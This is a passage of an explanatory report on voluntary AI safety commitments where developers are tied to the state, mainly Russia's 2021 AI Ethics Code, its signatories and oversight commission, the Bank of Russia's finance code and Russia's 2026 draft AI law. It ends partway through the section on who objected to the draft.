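# Voluntary AI safety commitments in Russia, China and other states closely tied to their AI industry

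## What voluntary AI commitments are and how state ties change them

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise, not required by law, that a company makes about how it will build, test or release artificial intelligence. A binding rule is a law, regulation or licence condition that the state can enforce with a penalty. Much of the world's AI policy since 2023 has been voluntary. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the pledges companies made to the US government, codes of conduct from Canada and the G7 group of rich democracies, and the commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Industry bodies in Russia and China have produced their own codes.

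In the United States, companies that make voluntary AI commitments are mostly separate from the government that might otherwise regulate them. In Russia, China and the Gulf, company and government often overlap. The state may own part of the developer, license its products, buy its services or supply its chairman. Promises from these state-linked companies are harder to interpret because it is not obvious who would enforce them or whose idea they were.

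### Codes, frameworks and models

An ethics code is the loosest kind of commitment. It lists principles such as fairness, transparency and human control, usually with no test of whether signatories follow them.

A safety framework is more specific. In it, a developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

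Much of the testing behind a framework is red-teaming, in which dedicated testers look for a model's weaknesses, often by searching for inputs that make it misbehave. A developer's options after a bad result depend on how it distributes the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can add filters later or withdraw access. But once it releases open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, it cannot recall the copies. It can therefore keep a promise to hold back a dangerous open-weight model only by acting before release.

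Most of these promises cover only frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, but definitions of the frontier differ. The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer some months behind the leaders could argue that it has no obligations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, uses a wider definition that includes specialised models, agents and robots, with no fixed threshold of computing power. The White House pledges changed scope within two months, as Wang and colleagues recount. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than the whole industry's current best; by September they applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which extended them to companies that trail their rivals.

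### What the Seoul Commitments ask

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, are the most detailed promise that American, Chinese and Gulf companies have all signed. Britain and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories. Those listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Abu Dhabi's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

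The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. Their core is a procedure:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model over its whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close its models are.
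3. It says which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
4. It goes on developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The other four paragraphs cover investing in better methods, assigning staff and resources, being transparent, and explaining how outsiders take part, "if at all". Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

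The obligation not to deploy is strict for a voluntary text, but the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the test, and judges whether the safeguard is good enough. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text provides for no inspector or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the commitments on the day but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

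Signatories are to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the home government, meaning the government of the country where the company is headquartered. They should also give that government details too sensitive to publish. The official announcement gave this role little attention, but it matters a good deal for state-linked companies, because the outside party best able to see whether a company in Abu Dhabi or Beijing is keeping its commitments may also be its owner or licensing authority.

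### Why a company keeps a promise nobody can enforce

Breaking a voluntary commitment can carry legal risk, since a consumer regulator may treat a false public statement as deception. But companies that keep such promises mostly do so for other reasons. A broken promise can damage a company's reputation. Business customers may refuse to buy, or may write the promise into a contract, which makes it enforceable between the two parties. Investors dislike scandals, and skilled researchers can resign or talk to journalists. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of ways to govern AI models in use, describes industry self-regulation as enforced through reputation, contract and bilateral pressure.

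All of this depends on outsiders finding out what companies actually do. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures often come with no monitoring, so a company can claim to take part while doing nothing, complying only partly, or complying in ways nobody can check. *Beyond Training* goes further and argues that self-regulation cannot provide credible certification even in principle, because the companies bound by the standard are the only ones setting it, so a certifier has to be independent of them.

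The threat of law may also lead a company to keep a promise, because it expects something worse if it doesn't. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf worked on this problem in the 1990s, and his *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994) examined negotiations inside an existing structure, such as a hierarchical organisation. The phrase "the shadow of hierarchy" comes from this body of work. Hierarchy here is the state's power to decide by legislation or executive order, and the shadow is the effect of that power on parties who are still free to settle matters among themselves. According to the Japanese political scientist Norio Kazama, Scharpf made the shadow a condition for such self-coordination to work.

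Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, treat a firm's response to the threat of legislation as depending on how likely legislators are to act and on what they would enact. As a rough example, suppose that a law would cost a company $100 million and that keeping a promise would certainly avert it. The company should spend up to about $10 million on keeping the promise if it puts the chance of the law at 10%, and up to $60 million if it puts the chance at 60%. If it thinks the law will never come, its only reasons to keep the promise are reputation and the market.

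The evidence is more mixed than the theory suggests. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental agreements in Europe's paper and PVC industries. The threat of legislation prompted companies to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had headed off the legislation, however, only a weak threat remained while companies carried them out, and the two industries performed differently because their market incentives differed. This makes the threat hard to rely on, since it is strongest before companies sign and fades when they have to do what they promised. Meyer (2012), in *Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy*, found that industry did not need the threat in the case of standardising freight transport equipment, and that the threat may have done harm there by politicising technical work.

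The theory is also limited by its focus on Europe, where Héritier and Lehmkuhl find their cases, and by their definition of hierarchy in terms of democratic government. Work on AI commitments has a similar slant. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026), for example, compares six arrangements for governing AI but leaves China out because a fair assessment would have required reading Chinese regulations. *Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse 2010) does look beyond the rich democracies, but at places where the state is too weak to enforce rules. Russia, China and the Gulf present the opposite difficulty. A government that can give a company orders has little need to bargain with it, so its reasons for asking for a voluntary promise instead need explaining.

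### Forms of state tie

A state can be tied to a developer in at least five ways, and most state-linked companies have more than one of them.

- Shareholding: the Russian state owns just over half of Sber, the country's largest bank and one of its main AI developers.
- Licences: in China, a company offering a public chatbot that could sway opinion must register the model and pass a security assessment, under 2023 rules that Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe.
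- Contracts: in July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Ties of this sort are not peculiar to authoritarian states.
- Party or security oversight: Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them.
- Shared personnel: the chairman of G42, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

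These ties can make a promise stronger. Without passing a new law, a state that owns a developer can replace its managers, and one that licenses a developer can keep its product off the market. The threat of state intervention, or "shadow of hierarchy", is therefore strong and permanent, at least on matters the government cares about. An official can ask for test results that a private American company could refuse to share. A state owner can also pay for safety work that ordinary shareholders would consider a waste.

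State ties can also make a voluntary commitment meaningless. A government that owns an AI developer shares in its profits and prestige, and may count on its models for economic growth or military strength, so strict enforcement would hurt the government's own interests. The best evidence that this matters comes from outside AI. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under two American environmental laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Government-owned facilities broke the rules significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized when they did. The paper's explanation is that public bodies can appeal over the regulator's head, and that regulators face political consequences for punishing a fellow agency. The facilities included power plants, hospitals and water utilities in a country with independent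 courts and a free press, so the result should be applied cautiously to AI developers in Moscow or Abu Dhabi. Still, those laws were binding and carried fines. State ownership would probably do at least as much damage to voluntary commitments, which carry no fines.

The other pressures weaken too. Reputational pressure depends on journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians, and staff pressure depends on people who can speak up and find another job. Where criticising a national champion is risky, outsiders learn less and say less. The independent certifier that *Beyond Training* calls for is also harder to find. A state research institute is formally independent of the company, but if its ministry's task is to promote the industry, it has some of the same conflict of interest. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report illustrates how close companies and state bodies are. Its contributors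 include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax alongside a research institute of China's industry ministry and the state-owned telephone companies, as well as academics from Britain and Germany. The report calls for mechanisms to check, compare and track safety commitments over time, so its contributors evidently recognise that such mechanisms are lacking.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the government wants from the pledge. A state that censors chatbots will vigorously enforce a pledge about forbidden content, but it may have much less interest in enforcing a pledge to hold back a model that would put the country ahead.

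### Three readings of a code

Any of these codes can be read as a constraint that changes what developers do, a shield that delays or softens binding rules, or a state instrument that advances the government's own aims. On the third reading, Kazama describes a school of researchers who argue that states keep their hold on supposedly self-governing networks and use them for state purposes.

| Reading | Evidence for | Evidence against |
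|---|---|---|
| Constraint | After signing, a company delays, restricts or cancels a model, or publishes tests it used to keep private, and no other pressure explains the change | Practice stays the same; signatories miss deadlines and nothing follows |
| Shield | Ministers or companies cite the code as a reason to postpone a law; the eventual law exempts signatories or asks for less than drafts did before the code | Binding rules arrive without delay and ask for more than the code, or attach penalties to its promises |
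| State instrument | Officials draft the code or recruit its signatories; the text includes government goals unrelated to safety; diplomats cite it abroad | Companies write it against official wishes; its terms limit the state's own use of AI and the state puts up with them |

All of this evidence is hard to interpret. Testing whether a pledge constrains a company requires guessing what the company would have done without it, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on this point after signing. The guess is harder in a state with licensing. A Chinese company that assesses a public chatbot before launch is obeying the 2023 rules, whether or not it has also pledged to do so, and the pledge should be credited only with what goes beyond the licence requirements.

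Timing can also mislead. When a law follows a voluntary code and resembles it, the code may have helped lead to the law, or the industry may in effect have drafted its own regulation. California's SB 53, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that several of them already had. Because a broken promise now carries a penalty, the law is evidence against the view that voluntary commitments shield companies from regulation. That evidence would be weaker if lawmakers had been ready to demand more and settled for what companies were already doing. Companies said they would observe the White House pledges until regulation on the same issues came into force. A pledge with that clause can serve as an interim step toward a law or as a reason not to hurry one, so these pledges don't fit either pattern neatly.

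A single code can fit more than one reading. If a government wants safer models, a code that constrains developers also serves the state. If it wants to avoid a new law for the time being, a code that shields companies suits both sides. This is not limited to authoritarian states. Two democratic governments solicited the Seoul Commitments, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented them as a "world first" on the opening day of a summit he was co-hosting. The commitments plainly served a state's diplomatic aims, but that does not settle whether they also changed what any developer did.

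## Russia's AI Ethics Code of 2021

Russia's AI Ethics Code is a voluntary set of principles for organisations that build, sell or use civilian AI. The AI Alliance, an association of five large companies and a state investment fund, launched it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Most of its clauses concern discrimination, privacy and human responsibility, and it contains little about the dangerous capabilities that the Seoul Commitments address. President Vladimir Putin asked for the code, and partly state-owned companies helped to write it.

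### From Putin's request to the signing

Putin raised the subject of AI ethics twice at AI Journey, an annual conference that Sber organises. In November 2019 he suggested that companies and the professional community think about moral rules for how people and AI interact, as TASS reported in *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. In December 2020 he called for a code. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, covered that speech.

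Organisations could decline to sign the code, but the state had called for one to be written. The business daily Kommersant (2021) reported that the national AI strategy and the federal AI project both provided for a code. At the launch, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that Putin had entrusted the AI community with writing one and that the result fully met the president's request, according to HSE University in Moscow, which took part in the drafting.

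TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* credits the code to the AI Alliance, the government's Analytical Center and the Economic Development Ministry. The AI Alliance says the Presidential Administration also supported the work, and that public discussions were held at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, and at the Civic Chamber, a consultative body. Chernyshenko said about 500 experts were involved. Sber evidently played a large part, since its first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, said on the day of the signing that the bank had "considerably contributed". According to Kommersant, only Sber, Yandex and the software company ABBYY had their own AI ethics rules before the code, which presumably gave them a head start in drafting it.

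The signing took place at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: the Beginning of Trust". Chernyshenko attended, as did Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration. Signatories used Gosklyuch, the state's mobile service for electronic signatures.

### Who owned the founding signatories

The state's hold over the alliance's six members varied a good deal.

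| Founding signatory | Business | Owner or controller in October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | Largest bank, AI developer | Russian state, with 50% plus one share |
| Gazprom Neft | Oil | Gazprom, with about 96%; the state holds just over half of Gazprom |
| Russian Direct Investment Fund | Sovereign wealth fund | Russian state, entirely |
| VK | Social networks | A holding company with most of the votes, shared by Alisher Usmanov's business group, Gazprombank and the state corporation Rostec |
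| Yandex | Search, taxis, AI developer | Dutch parent listed on Nasdaq; founder Arkady Volozh held the largest block of votes, and a "public interest foundation" could veto sales of large stakes |
| MTS | Mobile telephony | Sistema, the conglomerate of the businessman Vladimir Yevtushenkov |

VK moved closer to the state within two months of the signing. In December 2021 the insurer Sogaz and Gazprom-Media, both tied to Gazprom, took over most of the holding company that controlled it. VK's new chief executive was Vladimir Kiriyenko, the son of the official who had attended the signing. Yandex was formally private, but for a decade Sber had held a "golden share" that let it veto large sales, until the foundation took over that role.

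Besides the alliance, the first signatories included the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, the state-controlled telephone company Rostelecom and the Skolkovo Foundation, which the government set up to support technology companies. The private companies InfoWatch, which makes security software, and Cian, which runs a property website, also signed, as did several universities and research institutes.

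### What the text asks of signatories

The code has two parts, one on principles and one on how to apply them. Its six headings cover the priority of human interests, responsibility in building and using AI, human accountability for the consequences, use of AI where it benefits people, cooperation among developers, and honest information about what the technology can do. The fifth places the interests of AI development above those of competition and urges developers to share data, practices and warnings about security flaws.

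The strength of a signatory's commitment depends on the verb used. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), the official English text, uses "must" mostly for duties that exist anyway, such as obeying national law and protecting personal data. Developers "should" take steps against intentional discrimination and keep humans supervising their systems. The text only "encourages" them to assess risks and to tell users they are dealing with a machine. It also welcomes an outside risk assessment for critical applications, by a neutral party or an official body, provided this does not harm the system's performance, its security or the developer's trade secrets.

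The code's non-discrimination clause has a large exception. A company does not discriminate under the code if it openly declares that its system treats groups of users differently, even when those groups are defined by race, gender, political views or another protected characteristic.

One clause concerns future frontier models. It encourages signatories to cooperate in finding out how developers might build "general" AI and in preventing the threats it could bring, and says the state should control the use of such technology. The clause is much weaker than the Seoul text because it has no tests or thresholds, and no obligation to hold back a model. It is also odd for companies to volunteer for state control, though they may have expected to be on good terms with the state.

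Two limits on the code's scope matter more than most of its principles. First, the code applies only to matters that law and technical regulation do not yet cover, so its scope shrinks whenever parliament legislates on one of them, and no signatory can use it to claim an exemption from a statute. Second, its recommendations are for systems "used exclusively for civil (nonmilitary) purposes". Read literally, that excludes a system with both civilian and military uses, such as a vision model that works in a warehouse and on a drone. This limit has practical effect because one signatory, Istok, makes microwave electronics for military radar, and the code does not govern that work.

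The English text also omits parts of the Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, which lists the National Security Strategy and the national AI strategy among its legal foundations and twice calls on developers to take account of "national priorities". Where the Russian text calls for a national school of AI development, with national code repositories and money from Russian investors, the English one calls for an international school and doesn't specify the investors' nationality. The changes look like an adaptation for foreign signatories, who began joining in numbers in 2023.

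Signing may also bring rewards. Under both versions, joining and following the code "may be taken into account" when an organisation seeks support measures. Kommersant understood this to mean that ethical conduct could become a criterion for such support. Because the Russian state finances much of the technology sector, this could have been a real means of enforcement, but somebody would have to check who follows the code.

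### Ethics officers, commission and register

The checking falls to a commission, whose rules appear in the AI Alliance's *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023). The system works as follows:

1. An organisation applies to the AI Alliance on paper or online. The commission approves the application, or opens a discussion if it has doubts.
2. The new signatory appoints an ethics officer, preferably at once and otherwise within two months. The officer introduces the code inside the organisation and answers the commission's requests for information, unless the answer would breach confidentiality.
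3. The officers meet about once a year. They elect the commission and its chairman for two-year terms, with no limit on re-election, and they approve its rules.
4. The commission has at least seven members, drawn from the signatories, and meets at least quarterly. It issues recommendations, proposes changes to legislation, and writes an annual report on how signatories are applying the code.
5. The AI Alliance acts as secretariat. It organises votes, takes minutes and keeps the public register of signatories.
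6. Working groups develop methods for assessing risk, collect examples of practice and set criteria for judging compliance. Others cover single fields, such as medicine and justice.

Above the commission sits a supervisory council that brings together government, business, experts and religious bodies.

The commission does not consider how the code applies to government bodies, courts, parliament or the Bank of Russia, which has since issued its own code for finance. Yet Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional account, counts federal and regional government bodies among the signatories, which means these bodies can sign the code without the commission reviewing what they do.

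The code allows signatories to compile both best and worst practices. Publicizing bad examples could help other companies avoid them and do some damage to the offender's reputation. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, heads the working group in charge of the compilation, which includes staff from Sber, MTS and Rosatom. According to the Global Digital Forum, the output of other groups in the system includes guidelines on digital replicas of people, recommender systems and autonomous transport, declarations on generative AI and technology exports, and a separate code for healthcare. A 2024 white paper covers 42 ethical questions.

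The commission can also propose that the supervisory council expel a signatory for violating the code. The four grounds for deletion from the register are a violation of the code, the signatory's own request, its liquidation or reorganisation, and a failure, confirmed by the commission, to meet the code's requirements. The penalty for withholding information is much milder. If an ethics officer repeatedly refuses requests for information without good reason, the secretariat may ask the signatory to appoint somebody else.

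There is no public record that the commission has censured or expelled anyone. The code's website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, covers signings, forums, recommendations and annual ethics awards. It has a form for reporting unethical uses of AI and publishes answers to general questions, but no findings against a named company. No organisation dropped off the register of signatories, the AI Alliance's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ* (2024), between the editions of November 2024 and October 2025. Nobody seems to be removing outdated or duplicate entries either. The later edition still includes Rosbank, although it merged into T-Bank in January 2025 and the rules make most reorganisations a ground for removal, and it lists Rosatom's technical academy twice. The commission may have issued private warnings, since the rules do not require it to publish its annual report.

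### Counting the signatories

At the launch, Chernyshenko hoped for up to 100 more signatories by the end of 2021. About 30 organisations had joined by then. In November 2022 he announced a total of 113, according to the AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. The Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2023) gives a total of 226 for September 2023, and its notice *AEF 2024* (2024) gives over 370 for the following spring.

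DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a legal news item, reports that 423 organisations joined the code on 18 September 2024, bringing the total to 820. That implies 397 earlier signatories, a few short of the "more than 400" that the alliance had announced that summer, so one of the figures is slightly off.

Most of the new signatories promised less than earlier ones. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that the software association RUSSOFT and an association of AI laboratories had brought in their members as "associate" signatories. Associates declare support for the code but take no part in the system of ethics officers or the commission's work. The notice lists only ten companies that signed separately. If the 423 include those ten, about 413 organisations joined without appointing anyone to carry out the code.

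This helps to explain why the public register is much shorter than the alliance's count of signatories. In November 2024 the register's numbering ran to 325, while the alliance claimed more than 800. Associates seem to be listed only through their associations, and foreign signatories are not listed at all. These two groups account for most of the gap, but the absence of several dozen other organisations remains unexplained.

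The June 2025 claim of over 900 is easier to reconcile with the available counts. The register's numbering reached 453 in October 2025, and adding roughly 410 associates and 80 foreign signatories gives about 940. The website's counter stood at 1,294 in April 2026. Part of that rise again came through associations, three of which brought in 73 organisations in one day in September 2025.

Some full signatories also have little to do with AI development. The register includes Volgograd's planetarium and regional puppet theatre, along with an analytical centre belonging to the regional government. This cluster suggests that someone in the regional administration circulated the form.

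Many companies that do work with AI have never heard of the code. The MGIMO Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence* surveyed 80 small and medium-sized IT companies in and around Moscow and found that 49% were unfamiliar with the code and 82.5% set aside no money for ethics. The researchers recruited companies partly through industry events and personal contacts, which would tend to reach the better informed, so the true share unfamiliar with the code may be higher. MGIMO is the foreign ministry's university, and the director of its AI centre sits on the commission, so it has no obvious motive to discredit the code.

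### Signatories abroad

The first large group of foreign signatories joined at the Russia–Africa forum in St Petersburg in July 2023. Kalekye, writing for Kenya's public broadcaster, reported 15 companies from 12 countries. Ten of the countries were African: Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, Mali, Mozambique, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia. The other two were Cyprus and Israel. Organisations from Belarus joined later that year and in 2024.

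Another 33 organisations signed the code at a forum in Nizhny Novgorod in June 2025. They came from 22 countries, including India, Indonesia, Cuba, Saudi Arabia, Portugal and Britain, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). They brought the number of foreign signatories to over 80, according to the same notice, up from the more than 50 that the Global Digital Forum had counted shortly before the ceremony.

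The notice quotes Andrey Neznamov of Sber as secretary general of the AI Alliance Network, which Russia launched in December 2024 to connect national AI associations from the BRICS group of emerging economies and other countries. The code also has an international expert council with 40 members from 23 countries. Its foreign members mostly run small technology companies or non-profits, or teach at universities. One heads a Ghanaian–Russian trade centre, and another works for the Moroccan office of the World Youth Festival, a Russian government event. No developer of frontier models has a representative on the council, and the code has almost no influence abroad on how the most powerful systems behave.

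The code's diplomatic use is easier to see. In January 2024 Putin ordered officials to put AI ethics on the agenda of Russia's BRICS presidency, as Nairobi Business Monthly's *AI ethics issue to be in agenda of Russian presidency in BRICS* (2024) reported. The code's website records a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran and a commission meeting at the Russian foreign ministry. The code also has a commercial motive. At the 2021 launch Tatiana Matveeva, who heads the president's directorate for information technology, said it would help Russian developers win acceptance in foreign markets. RUSSOFT's president, Valentin Makarov, argued in 2024 that the Russian market was too small for companies to become leaders, and called for common AI standards and regulation with BRICS countries.

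### Sber as developer and author of policy

Sber builds GigaChat, one of Russia's main language models, and Kommersant describes it as the corporation officially "responsible" for developing AI in the country. The bank also has a role in AI policy through Neznamov, who in 2022 ran its centre for AI regulation and headed the AI Alliance's working group on the same subject, according to the AI Alliance's *Twenty organizations have joined the AI Ethics Code* (2022). The AI Alliance's *Team of contributors* (2025) lists him as editor-in-chief of the white paper and Yandex's Krainov as scientific editor. Neznamov now sits on the working group that assesses compliance and chairs the code's commission, where he would be judging his own employer's product if the commission received a complaint about GigaChat.

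The alliance's influence extends to binding rules. In January 2023 Putin told it to propose support measures for AI projects and ways to give Russian developers access to anonymised personal data, according to Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects*. A law of August 2024 then allowed the digital ministry to require companies and other holders of personal data to anonymise it and upload it to a state system, where approved users can work with it. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (2025), by Neznamov and his Sber colleagues Chache and Churilova, reports that the government's framework for regulating AI expired at the end of 2024 and that the alliance drafted an updated version to run until 2030. The article presents the drafting as ordinary coordination between the market and the authorities.

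### A stage before law or a gift to industry

The code's defenders argue that ethics should come first and law later. Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS on the day of the signing that regulation inevitably lags and should, because ethical norms need discretion and are hard to turn into rigid rules. She added that the code would probably change little unless companies and government changed their practices. Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal scholar at HSE who helped draft the code, expected technical standards and legislation to incorporate its provisions. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova made a similar prediction at the mass signing of 2024. She also saw the growing number of signatories as a sign that the norms were becoming universal, though the associate memberships weaken that argument considerably.

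Neznamov and colleagues defend the wider system. They describe it as a "hybrid" of statute, ethics and technical standards that tries to balance innovation against the public interest, and contrast it with the European Union's single AI Act. They also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who considered regulation a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. They treat this fall as good news, but a critic could equally cite it as a sign of weak regulation, since companies have little reason to complain about rules that carry no penalty.

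*The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), by Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime, makes that criticism most fully, drawing on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. Papyshev and Yarime found that large technology companies had strongly influenced the regulatory regime and used the opportunity to remove concrete regulatory measures from the policy. They call the result a "regulatory gift" because the government deliberately lifted burdens from local companies, partly to protect the sector from sanctions, believing that innovation would benefit the public more than consumer protection. They warn of ethics washing, in which a company advertises principles instead of changing what it does. Krainov came close to conceding the point at the launch, when he said that the code let companies tell society publicly that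 "we are good", as well as helping developers avoid known mistakes.

The interviews are valuable because the interviewees watched the policy take shape, but the study covers only the code's first year. Its account also complicates the idea that the code was a shield against regulation, because it suggests that the Russian government did not want to regulate. At the code's launch, MTS's chief executive, Vyacheslav Nikolaev, urged businesses to limit themselves without waiting for binding rules, which sounds like a response to the threat of regulation, or the "shadow of hierarchy". But that threat was faint if the government was choosing to lift burdens.

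Russia meanwhile passed binding rules on narrower subjects. A 2023 law requires websites to disclose that they use recommendation algorithms and to explain them publicly, which directly affects Yandex and VK. Since 2024, companies that test AI under experimental legal regimes have had to insure themselves against harm to people and property. The code did not stop legislation where officials had a specific concern. It may have made a general AI law seem less urgent, and Russia passed none before 2026. But the government's preference for light rules would explain the delay just as well.

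Some Russians wanted a firmer approach from the start. Yury Zhdanov, head of the Russian section of the International Police Association, welcomed the code as a step forward but called it a recommendation that would need a state regulator behind it, according to crimescience.ru. An editorial in the Moscow newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2024) objected even to voluntary rules, warning that pressing ethics on an industry still at the start-up stage could make Russia fall behind. Neither the editorial nor the code's defenders have given an example of a project that the code slowed, so there is little evidence that it constrains anyone.

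Documents best support the reading of the code as a state instrument. The president commissioned it, two government bodies helped to write it, and the national AI strategy, as amended in 2024, aims to promote Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad. *Russia China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, goes further. It argues that an ethical framework led by BRICS would let authoritarian governments use advanced AI while keeping firm control at home, and it notes that Putin had called for an update to the code. The code's references to national priorities and state control of general AI partly support this argument. But the code also asks developers to prevent discrimination over political views and to respect users' free will, which a government intent on control would hardly want enforced. The state could accept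 those clauses without constraining itself much, because the code's commission has no authority over government bodies.

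## Russia's finance code of 2025 and AI law of 2026

Russia passed its first law devoted to AI in July 2026, almost five years after the AI Alliance launched its ethics code. In between, the central bank wrote a separate voluntary code for the financial industry. If voluntary codes delayed binding rules in Russia, evidence of this should appear in the reasons officials gave for the bank's code and in the arguments that reshaped the law.

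### The Bank of Russia's advisory code

The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, also supervises its banks and insurers. In July 2025 it announced a Code of Ethics for AI in Finance, which it had written and sent to financial institutions. The code's five principles are human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. The bank's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) says institutions should tell clients when they are dealing with AI and let them refuse it. The bank also proposes that institutions regularly check the quality of their AI, keep personal data confidential and manage the risks.

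Stanislav Korop, acting director of the bank's financial technology department, said the bank made the code advisory after studying trends abroad and discussing practice with the market. It had concluded that soft regulation was "the most appropriate option for the Russian market at the current stage". He did not say what harm binding rules would do. The phrase "at the current stage" leaves the bank free to introduce binding rules later.

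The finance code is a supervisor's recommendation that nobody signs. A bank that receives it has promised its customers nothing, so the public has less to hold it to than under the 2021 code, with its register and ethics officers. Ignoring the code breaks no rule, but the Bank of Russia can inspect recipients, fine them and withdraw their licences, so the recommendation has some force if inspectors ask about AI. The Bank of Russia's announcement mentions no inspections or reporting, only an offer to help institutions exchange experience.

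Ten months later the Bank of Russia decided to continue with soft regulation. Its *AI in finance* (2026) states that the market "already follows" the code's recommendations, but gives no figures and names no institutions. The bank planned to compile best practices with the institutions, but did not mention collecting examples of bad practice, which the 2021 code allows.

This is the closest any Russian authority has come to citing a voluntary code as grounds for holding off binding rules, though the notice reports the market's compliance and the choice of soft regulation without linking them. According to the notice, market participants also wanted "favourable regulatory conditions". Sber benefits from the policy both as a bank and as an AI developer.

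### The draft of March 2026

Attempts at a wider law predate both codes. Neznamov and colleagues list a 2016 bill on robots from the company of Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet group that became VK, and a model convention that a research centre proposed in 2017. Neither became law, and the ethics code was not the reason, since it did not yet exist. In February 2025, public discussion of a draft law on AI systems began, and a working group met at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament.

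On 18 March 2026 the government published a much more ambitious text, which the digital ministry had drafted. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* reports that the public consultation closed on 15 April. The draft divided the industry into roles and gave each its own duties, which the law firm BGP Litigation (2026) set out in detail:

- Developers of models had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, document how the model worked and where its limits lay, and model the risks of its intended use.
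- Operators of AI systems had to test whether people could use them unlawfully, keep a record of incidents, and suspend a system at once if it threatened life, health, property, the environment or state security.
- Owners of AI services had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious, and limit the generation of illegal content.
- Users were not to bypass a system's safety mechanisms.

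People affected by an autonomous decision would also have gained the right to demand an explanation and a review involving a human. In cases that the government would specify, companies would have had to offer service without AI, which would have turned part of the Bank of Russia's recommendation into law. People could also have claimed compensation for harm. Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for defects they could have found with reasonable care, unless they had taken steps to prevent the harmful result.

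Federal agencies could carry out unscheduled inspections of operators and issue binding orders. Large social networks had to check for synthetic audio and video themselves, then remove unlabelled material or warn users about it. These provisions were to take effect in September 2027 and did not apply to defence or state security.

The draft set no specific penalties. BGP Litigation noted that it protected people from automated decisions noticeably less than Russia's existing personal data law, which generally forbids decisions with legal consequences based on automated processing alone unless the person consents in writing.

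The draft also favoured domestic technology. Only "trusted" models that met the requirements of two security agencies could run in state information systems and in important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations. To have "sovereign" or "national" status, a model had to be developed at every stage by Russian citizens and companies, using data sets assembled in Russia.

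### Who objected, and what they got

The draft's duties would also have applied to companies that don't train models. The law firm KKMP noted that a business would have counted as an operator even if it only connected to someone else's model or added its own prompts and filters. This helps explain why most of the objectors named in the press were large users of AI.

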